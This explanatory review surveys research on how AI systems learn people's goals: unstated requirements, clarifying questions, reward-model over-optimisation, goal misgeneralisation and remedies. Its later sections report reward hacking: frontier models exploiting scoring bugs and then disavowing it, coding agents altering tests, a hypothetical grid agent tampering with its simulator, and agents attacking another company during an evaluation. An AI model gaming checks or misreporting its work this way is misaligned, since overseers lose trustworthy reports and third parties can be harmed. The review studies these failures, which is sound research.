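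### Requirements that nobody states

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether AI agents meet requirements that a user would expect but not mention. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training AI. Their test has 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone, each with a simple request and a complication that the agent can discover by exploring the phone. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space wouldn't want it to delete files that have no backup.

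In another task, a user wants to share a colleague's earbuds so they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone sends different sound to each ear, and its balance is set far to the right. So a good assistant has to connect the earbuds, combine the two channels and centre the balance. Combining the channels pauses the podcast, so the assistant also has to press play again.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement, of which there were typically three to five:

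| Model | Tasks passed | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (best open-weight model) | 27.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |

To see why models failed, the researchers examined 156 attempts that met some requirements but not others, concentrating on cases where the agent could have found the missing information. Often the agent hadn't looked for it, such as when it changed a setting without checking the calendar, or turned on a feature but missed another setting that the feature needed. Letting models reason for longer raised the pass rate by about 1.5 percentage points for two of them and left the others the same or slightly worse. These failures seem to come more from not looking for the context than from misunderstanding it.

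The pass rates do not show how often these agents would fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely, which excluded tasks that all the models found easy. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, even when that was the most sensible step. The researchers say this reflects assistants working in the background. The tests show that a model can sometimes pass the hard tasks and still be unreliable at them. Newer models may do better.

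### When to infer and when to ask

People normally infer what a speaker has left out, but they stop doing this with someone whose omissions are unreliable. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested whether language models do the same. The models had to build structures from coloured blocks by following instructions from two speakers. Some instructions left out a colour or a number of blocks. For example, "Stack three red blocks, then build a yellow stack beside them" leaves out the number of yellow blocks.

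The natural inference is that it should match the red one. This kind of inference was always right with one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but with the other, Literal Lisa, it was right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions. The models weren't told about this difference, but they saw the intended structure after each attempt.

With Pia, GPT-5.1 made the natural inference in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%. They were given no examples of how to fill the gaps, so this is good evidence that they had already learned this kind of context. The models also rated their confidence in their answers on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, compared with 0.28 points lower for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. When the instructions were complete, the models' ratings were the same for both speakers.

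In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per structure. They gained 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one, and a question cost 5 points. Asking therefore guarantees 5 points if the model then builds correctly, while guessing is better only if the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. For the 12 incomplete instructions from each speaker, a perfect builder would score:

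| Strategy | With Pia | With Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

None of the models came close to asking only Lisa. Gemini asked an average of 11.75 questions with Pia and 12 with Lisa, and Claude asked 8.5 and 9.5. GPT-5.1 had been the best at identifying when its inferences were unreliable, but it rarely used questions to check them. It asked almost none with Pia and none with Lisa, and only 73.1% of its structures were correct.

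All three models also described Pia's instructions as easier to follow, but attributed this to Lisa leaving out information more often, when both speakers left it out equally often. Bila and colleagues compare the models with people who did a similar task, in which questions got no reply. Half of these people asked at least one question anyway, and those who did asked on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. The conditions were too different for a fair comparison, but people adjusted their questions to the speaker even though they gained nothing by asking.

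The experiment used only one kind of inference, and a fixed penalty for asking questions is artificial. The penalty had a large effect on how often models asked, though. In a pilot test without it, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction. A household robot that did this would be exhausting, so a robot needs some idea of how disruptive a question would be, which its owner is unlikely to state.

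### How much is missing

Sometimes the robot needs more than one answer. Suppose it asks whether guests are coming. If nobody is coming, the jigsaw can stay where it is. If guests are coming, the robot also needs to know whether the daughter has finished the jigsaw, so it can decide whether to put the pieces in their box or move the jigsaw on a board.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built 5,251 problems of this kind in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most problems, they could calculate *k*, the smallest number of missing facts that would settle the answer whatever those facts turned out to be. In the jigsaw example, *k* is 2. They asked models to estimate *k*, choose the facts needed, and solve the problem by requesting one fact at a time.

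The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer, and telling them how many facts were missing helped them only slightly in choosing the right ones. They answered the logic problems correctly when given all the missing facts, so they could use the information but had failed to ask for it.

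A model can score well on a test of understanding by knowing what is usual, which doesn't help when the case is unusual. In an earlier medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters got about 60–70% of the cases right from the incomplete description alone. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by using several versions of each problem, with the same opening information but different answers.

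In four of the five subject areas, the model could choose from a list of the facts it might request. Its failures there can't be due to a missing item on the list, which is the problem for robots with a fixed set of features. At home, the robot would have to think of the daughter's plans before it could ask about them, and nobody would tell it that it had stopped asking too early.

### Training a model to ask

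Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tried to improve a model's questions with reinforcement learning. They define the value of a question by how much the answer is likely to improve the result:

value of asking = average value of the best action after hearing the answer − value of the best action now

Asking a reliable owner raised the average from 0 to 6 for the robot that put the chance of guests at 60%, so that question was worth 6 points. Now suppose the family prefers one of two tablecloths, and the robot has no idea which. The right one is worth half a point and the wrong one nothing. Asking raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, so the question is worth only 0.25 points, even though the robot is more uncertain about the tablecloth than about the guests.

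The purpose of a request can change these values. If somebody wants a picture of a family at breakfast, an assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more.

To train their assistant, the researchers started with very detailed descriptions of images. They split each description into separate details, hid some of them, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who had the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. Some simulated users were more patient than others. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details it included in its final description, so recovering two of three gave a reward of about 0.67.

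The researchers then tested the assistant in a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. People wrote their own requests to try to produce an image that matched a reference picture. With the trained assistant, the images matched significantly better, and people needed less time and answered fewer questions.

This is encouraging evidence that training can improve how well an assistant asks questions, even when the training uses simulated users. It is less clear that the assistant learned which details matter most. Pranav M R and colleagues' scores count every hidden detail equally. Weighting the details by importance made almost no difference, though the procedure was already more likely to hide important ones. The goal was also complete before the conversation began, because somebody had written the description or the participant could look at the picture. A parent who hasn't decided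 whether the robot may finish the jigsaw for her doesn't yet have a complete goal. Neither the simulated users nor the participants had to say what their image was for.

### Whose context?

Language models learn some people's context better than others'. "Guests are coming at eight" means that the table must be ready by eight in one household and by half past eight in another. Moving a child's jigsaw without asking would be rude in some homes but not in others. If most of the text a model learned from describes one kind of household, its default assumptions will probably suit that household best, and people who live differently will have to explain more of what they want.

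Feedback from a narrow group, such as InstructGPT's mostly English-speaking contractors, can add another skew. In Stańczak and colleagues' example, a chatbot suggests a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is illegal. The chatbot may well have learned the local law from its training text, but it might not use that knowledge unless the user mentions where they live.

Tests of unstated requirements can easily miss how expectations differ between people. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter varied the age, occupation and health of their imaginary users. Two experts checked that each task's requirements reflected shared expectations and not its author's quirks, and everyone had to agree before a task was included. This makes the test fairer, but it removes expectations that the writers and checkers disagree on, and keeps any that they share but other people don't. The researchers acknowledge that their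 requirements may not represent users of different cultures, ages and technical backgrounds.

This also complicates Barnett's standard of judging about as well as an average person. People often disagree about what to do even when they have the same information, as the five people who judged objects on untidy desks did. A model could give the most common answer to every question and still be wrong about one particular family every time. An assistant that serves one household would do better to start with common assumptions and change them quickly when the family objects, which depends on treating those assumptions as guesses.

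### What a reward model inherits

A reward model built from a language model starts with what the language model has learned. Before training on any comparisons, it may already represent the difference between an intact jigsaw and a broken one, or between a dinner party and an ordinary evening. The comparisons then only have to teach it which differences should affect the score, as Leike and colleagues hoped. This is a strong reason to expect learned objectives to capture more than the comparisons seem to contain, and it helps explain why reward models can be useful after tens of thousands of comparisons instead of billions.

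But the comparisons may not pick out the right difference. Suppose the language model already represents both how empty the table is and how well the result serves the family's purpose. In training, every table holds only plates, so the clip with the emptier table also serves the purpose better. Say the preferred clip is 1 point ahead on both measures, and people choose it 80% of the time. Any two weights that add up to 1.386 fit these choices equally well under the Bradley–Terry model. They disagree when there is a jigsaw and no guests are coming, because sweeping everything off the table is then 1 point better for emptiness and 1 point worse for the family's purpose:

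| Weight on emptiness | Weight on purpose | Predicted preference for clearing the plates | Predicted preference for sweeping off the jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 20% |

All three reward models contain the knowledge that would protect the jigsaw, but only the last one reliably uses it. A better language model wouldn't necessarily help because, as one participant in the debate over Barnett's post argued, it makes unintended goals easier to pick out as well as the intended one. Knowledge and goals may also improve at different rates, according to another argument from that debate. A model that has learned something false will tend to make wrong predictions, which training can correct. But a reward model that puts all its weight on emptiness makes no mistakes on this training data, so training has no error to correct.

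In experiments by Pitis and colleagues, standard reward models often used a stated context correctly but sometimes largely ignored it. Training on examples in which the context reversed the preference helped considerably. Developers may therefore be able to improve the objective without teaching the model much about the world. They would do this by choosing comparisons that distinguish the intended goal from alternatives, which requires thinking of those alternatives first.

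The system that the reward model trains also usually starts as a language model, and the penalty for moving away from that starting point helps preserve what it learned from text. A robot may therefore leave the jigsaw alone even if its reward model gives no points for doing so, because people in its training text tend to do the same. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence that the learned objective had captured the context, and more training on that objective could make the behaviour worse.

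## Does the learned goal hold up under optimisation and in new situations?

A reward model can match people's judgements on nearly every ordinary case and still fail when a system optimises for its score. Optimisation selects for high scores, and an attempt can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of the household robot's attempts correctly but greatly overrates the other 1%, such as those where the robot glues the jigsaw to the table. If the robot keeps only its highest-scoring attempt, it will keep an overrated one whenever there is one. The chance that at least one attempt is overrated is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with ten attempts, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. The more attempts the robot chooses from, the more likely it is to act on one of the reward model's mistakes, even though the model is still 99% accurate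 on random attempts.

### Leaving something out

An objective may omit something that people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about, in a world with limited resources.

Suppose the robot has ten minutes before guests arrive to split between clearing the table (a minutes) and protecting fragile things (b minutes). The true value of the result is √a + √b, so each extra minute on either job adds less than the one before. The robot's objective is a alone. Its initial plan gives four minutes to each job and leaves two unused.

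| Minutes clearing (a) | Minutes protecting (b) | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the robot uses its spare minutes for clearing, and both the score and the true value rise. After that, it can only clear for longer by spending less time protecting. A designer who stopped testing at the second row would conclude that the objective works.

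Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is a general pattern. As long as some of an omitted good is left, the robot can raise its score by trading a little of it for something the objective counts. So if the robot's search settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted good is at its minimum. The person can end up worse off by any amount if pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted good can fall far enough. This holds whichever goods the designer includes, as long as at least one is missing.

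In the paper's example, a system ranks posts for a website whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. As the system optimises this objective, total value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens when the objective includes any other two of the four things they value.

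The second condition limits the damage in the kitchen, because the robot can't spend less than zero minutes on protection. If it had started with two minutes on each job, which is worth 2.83, even the result in the last row of the table would be an improvement.

The theorem also applies to objectives that ignore something completely, whereas a reward model learned from comparisons may give it some weight, but too little. If the robot learned √a + 0.5√b, it would choose eight minutes for a and two for b, a result worth 4.24, which is still better than the original plan. If it gave protection a tenth of its true weight, the result would be worth only 3.46. This favours learned objectives, because an objective that roughly captures everything that matters can be safer than one that measures only half of it exactly.

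### Mistaking a means for an end

Some small errors do far more harm than these. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that give points for something people want only because of what it leads to.

The example has three states, which we can call an ordinary day, a laid table and a dinner with friends. An ordinary day is worth 0. A laid table is worth −1, because nobody can use it for anything else, and the dinner is worth 100. On an ordinary day, the friends have a 1% chance of being free. If they are, the robot can lay the table, serve dinner the next day, and then return to ordinary days. It can also leave the table laid and keep putting the dinner off.

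Now suppose the learned reward function is right about everything except the laid table, to which it gives +1 instead of −1:

| What the robot does | True average per day | Learned average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Serves dinner whenever the friends are free | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Lays the table once and never serves dinner | −1 | 1.00 |

An error of 2 points, on a scale of up to 100, makes the worst plan look best. Dinners are rare, so they add only about one point a day on average, and the robot can collect as much by leaving the table laid. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this kind of example, confusing means and ends even slightly leads to the worst possible result if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

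Learning from comparisons can easily produce such an error. A judge who sees the robot laying the table may prefer that clip because she expects dinner to follow, but the usual method assumes that she is scoring only what the clip contains. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way when comparing single steps, a reward model trained on unlimited data will learn how promising each situation is instead of how good it is in itself. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. The harmless shaping bonus that Skalse and colleagues describe is subtracted when the robot leaves a state, whereas here the robot receives the bonus again every day it stays.

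Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment on Atari games, described in the paper. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of the confusion probably doesn't hold in real settings. They expect problems where people can rarely get what they really want but can repeat an unpleasant step towards it as often as they like. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder that learned from professional transcripts. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is an early step in treatment, so the AI might repeat that step forever, especially since it can get no more reward from a patient who is cured.

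One possible remedy, described in Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), is to assume that people's choices depend on both the clip and what they expect to happen afterwards, and to learn the two separately. This seems a clear improvement on the usual assumption, but in the three-state example the separation would have to be almost perfect.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly a reward model becomes unreliable as a language model is optimised against it. Getting all the judgements from people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of the small models and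 used the large one to check the results.

They tracked how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour using *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If d is the square root of that distance, and the system simply picks the best of n answers, the true score follows this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

α is how much the system gains at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true score would peak at 1 when the system picks the best of about 150 answers, and fall to 0.66 when it picks the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d inside the brackets.

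Simple random errors would not make the true score fall. If the errors were unrelated to the true quality of the answers and varied as much as it did, half of every extra point on the learned score would reflect a real improvement, and the true score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must also be another problem, such as errors that grow much larger on unfamiliar answers.

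Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. Bigger language models gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

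Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

true gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the system may move from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a system with no information about any other answer can do no better than pick the best of those. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of a large number of answers beats the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

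More comparisons therefore raise the limit very slowly. Going from a thousand to a million raises it by about 41%, and doubling the limit would take a trillion. The formula also suggests that K, which measures how hard to optimise, should grow with log M. A smaller K leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused, and a larger one risks over-optimising.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. This is a very good fit, given that the theory treats each answer's quality as independent of the others, while real reward models use what they learn about one answer to judge similar ones.

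In both studies, the model that stood in for people judged the same text that the smaller models received. The experiments therefore measure errors caused by too little data or too small a model. They couldn't detect the effect of context missing from the prompt, such as a dinner party that nobody mentioned, and more comparisons would not correct for it.

### How much information would be enough?

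Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much an objective would have to contain for an extremely capable system to pursue it safely. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and that nobody changes once the system has started. Their answer is a lower limit:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. D measures how much better a safe result is than the result of optimising an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a safe result is worth 0.5 and an unrelated objective leads to about 0.01. D is then 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people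 want. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so that would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, it would take 2.3 billion.

The limit is so high because the objective has to identify a good outcome, good alternatives in case that outcome turns out to be impossible, and alternatives to those.

Their example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so the software still passes. A designer could easily forbid either trick after seeing it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

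The theorem's weakest assumption is that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People and reward models both generalise from one outcome to others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the amount of information required stays enormous if the outcomes in a group are about equally hard to reach. Their argument is less convincing for reward models built from language models, which start with a great deal of information about what people want. Information from any source counts towards the limit, and even a few million bits is not much compared with the text those models learned from, though that text may not contain the right information.

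In their model, a system that acts at random is harmless because it isn't competent enough to do serious damage. They also prove that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, some objective, optimised to a limited degree, gives a better result than acting at random. An imperfect objective can therefore be useful if the system doesn't optimise it too hard.

### The right objective and the wrong goal

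The failures described so far come from a wrong objective. Training on a correct objective can also produce a system that pursues a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

The standard example is a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a platform game called CoinRun. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so running there earned just as much reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to its old spot.

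The same could happen in the kitchen with a perfect reward model. Suppose that in training, extra chairs appeared at the table only when guests were coming. The robot could learn to move the jigsaw whenever it sees extra chairs, and it would receive full reward. If somebody later puts extra chairs there because the floor in the next room is wet, the robot would move the jigsaw even though no guests are coming.

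To tell the two failures apart, a designer can ask the objective to score the bad behaviour:

| What went wrong | Score the objective gives the bad behaviour | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits or misjudges something | High | Correct the objective, or optimise it less |
| The system learned a different goal from a correct objective | Low | Train in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour |

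With a correct objective, more optimisation is not harmful in itself, and it might help if the robot kept training after the evening with the wet floor. But the family's robot may no longer be learning. It would then keep moving the jigsaw, because the penalty its objective gives for this would no longer change its behaviour.

The family may also be unable to tell the two failures apart. If the judges saw only evenings when extra chairs meant guests, the reward model might learn to reward responding to the chairs, and then the objective would be wrong too. In both cases, the training left out the situation that would have shown the difference between extra chairs and guests.

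### Reward hacking in frontier models

These problems also affect the most capable models, which can generally recognise a bad solution. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the models had raised their scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

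This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can understand a goal without pursuing it. When asked, the models could answer that their solution was not what the user wanted, so a better explanation of the task would probably not have prevented it. A model's answer about its strategy may differ from whatever guided it during the task, but the evidence fits the distinction between representing the purpose of a goal and being rewarded for serving that purpose.

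By June 2026, cheating had made it hard to measure how capable a model was. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The cheating must have been common, or had a large effect on the hardest tasks, to make one estimate more than 20 times the other. Someone who saw only the scores could not have chosen between the two estimates.

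Other researchers have found that some coding agents change the tests instead of fixing the program. Marklund and colleagues compare this to the agent that modifies the grid simulator. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) cites a much more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, while trying to score well on an evaluation.

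None of these cases isolates the effect of learning an objective from people. Developers also train frontier models on tasks that a program checks, and the models could have learned to exploit the checker from those tasks. The models were also not being trained while METR tested them, so they weren't literally maximising a reward. Marklund and colleagues say some researchers worry that a trained model may behave as if it still had an objective to maximise. They leave the question of when such a model is safe to future work.

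### Staying close to familiar behaviour

The most common protection is a penalty for behaving differently from the starting system. This makes sense if the reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in its training data.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the language model from moving as far along the curve, but didn't improve its true score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the settings they used. Stopping early is still very useful if the designer knows when to stop, and Aouad and colleagues' formula is a step towards predicting when.

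The penalty also measures how unusual a behaviour is, not how harmful. Suppose the starting system glues the jigsaw down in one attempt out of 1,000. A system that always glues it has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9, from the starting system. That is well within the range that Gao and colleagues explored, since picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of about 10. Always using a brilliant plan that the starting system produces equally rarely would incur the same penalty, so the penalty can't distinguish a move like AlphaGo's from cheating.

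Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more precise restriction, under which the robot must not change anything its objective omits. In the example with ten minutes, it would have to keep b at 4, so it could use only the two spare minutes, and every gain in its score would be a real gain. But the robot would need to know what its objective omits. It wouldn't need to know this to follow a rule against changing anything at all, but Shah and colleagues' toy train example showed how badly such a rule works when people want something to change.

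### Fresh feedback

People can also correct the objective as they see what the robot does with it. When the robot reaches six minutes of clearing and four of protecting, an extra minute of protecting is worth more than an extra minute of clearing. The owner could then switch the objective to b and stop the robot at five minutes of each, the best possible division, which is worth 4.47.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular corrections of this kind can guarantee improvement, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The person also has to see everything that matters and know which part matters most at the moment. She therefore has to supply the context that the objective lacks, and the method fails if she is misled about what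 the robot has done.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested fresh feedback by repeating the whole RLHF cycle four times. Each time, they collected new comparisons of the latest system's answers and trained a new reward model. The language model had 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model again made the comparisons in place of people.

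Over-optimisation generally shrank with each round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round, not just the latest, helped considerably. But most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried. Starting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far the system could improve. Systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

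These results are encouraging and agree with Christiano and colleagues' early finding that judges need to keep giving feedback as a system changes. But they come from very small models and a simulated judge that never gets tired or misses anything. Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

### Several reward models instead of one

A robot that could detect where its reward model was unreliable could ask for help there and act freely elsewhere. Van Roy points out that King Midas's story would have ended happily if the genie had asked whether he also wanted his food to turn to gold. The robot in inverse reward design is cautious because it is similarly uncertain about its reward.

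A practical way to estimate this doubt is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and see where they disagree. Formenti and colleagues use this disagreement to look for mistakes before a system can exploit them. One language model writes an answer meant to minimise disagreement among the reward models, and another sees that answer and writes an alternative meant to maximise it. People could then judge the pairs that cause the most disagreement. In small experiments with a simulated judge, this search found more pairs that the reward models ranked incorrectly.

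Combining reward models can also make the score itself more reliable, but only if they make different mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out how accurate a group of models can be when each question has two possible answers and the models' scores follow a bell curve. Suppose each model alone is right 84% of the time:

| Number of models | Accuracy if their errors are independent | Accuracy if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
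|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

A group of 100 models is almost perfect if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, increasing the group from four models to 100 adds only two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues respond by adjusting how much each model counts, using a small set of questions with known answers. This made the combination more robust in their tests on mathematics and questions about images. To apply this method to the kitchen table, somebody would first have to supply correct verdicts, including some for cases the reward models get wrong.

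Reward models tend to make the same error when their training data lacks context. If none of the clips shows a glued jigsaw, all the models may rate gluing one as acceptable. A robot that asks its owner only when its reward models disagree would then glue down the jigsaw without asking. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree on a wrong preference.
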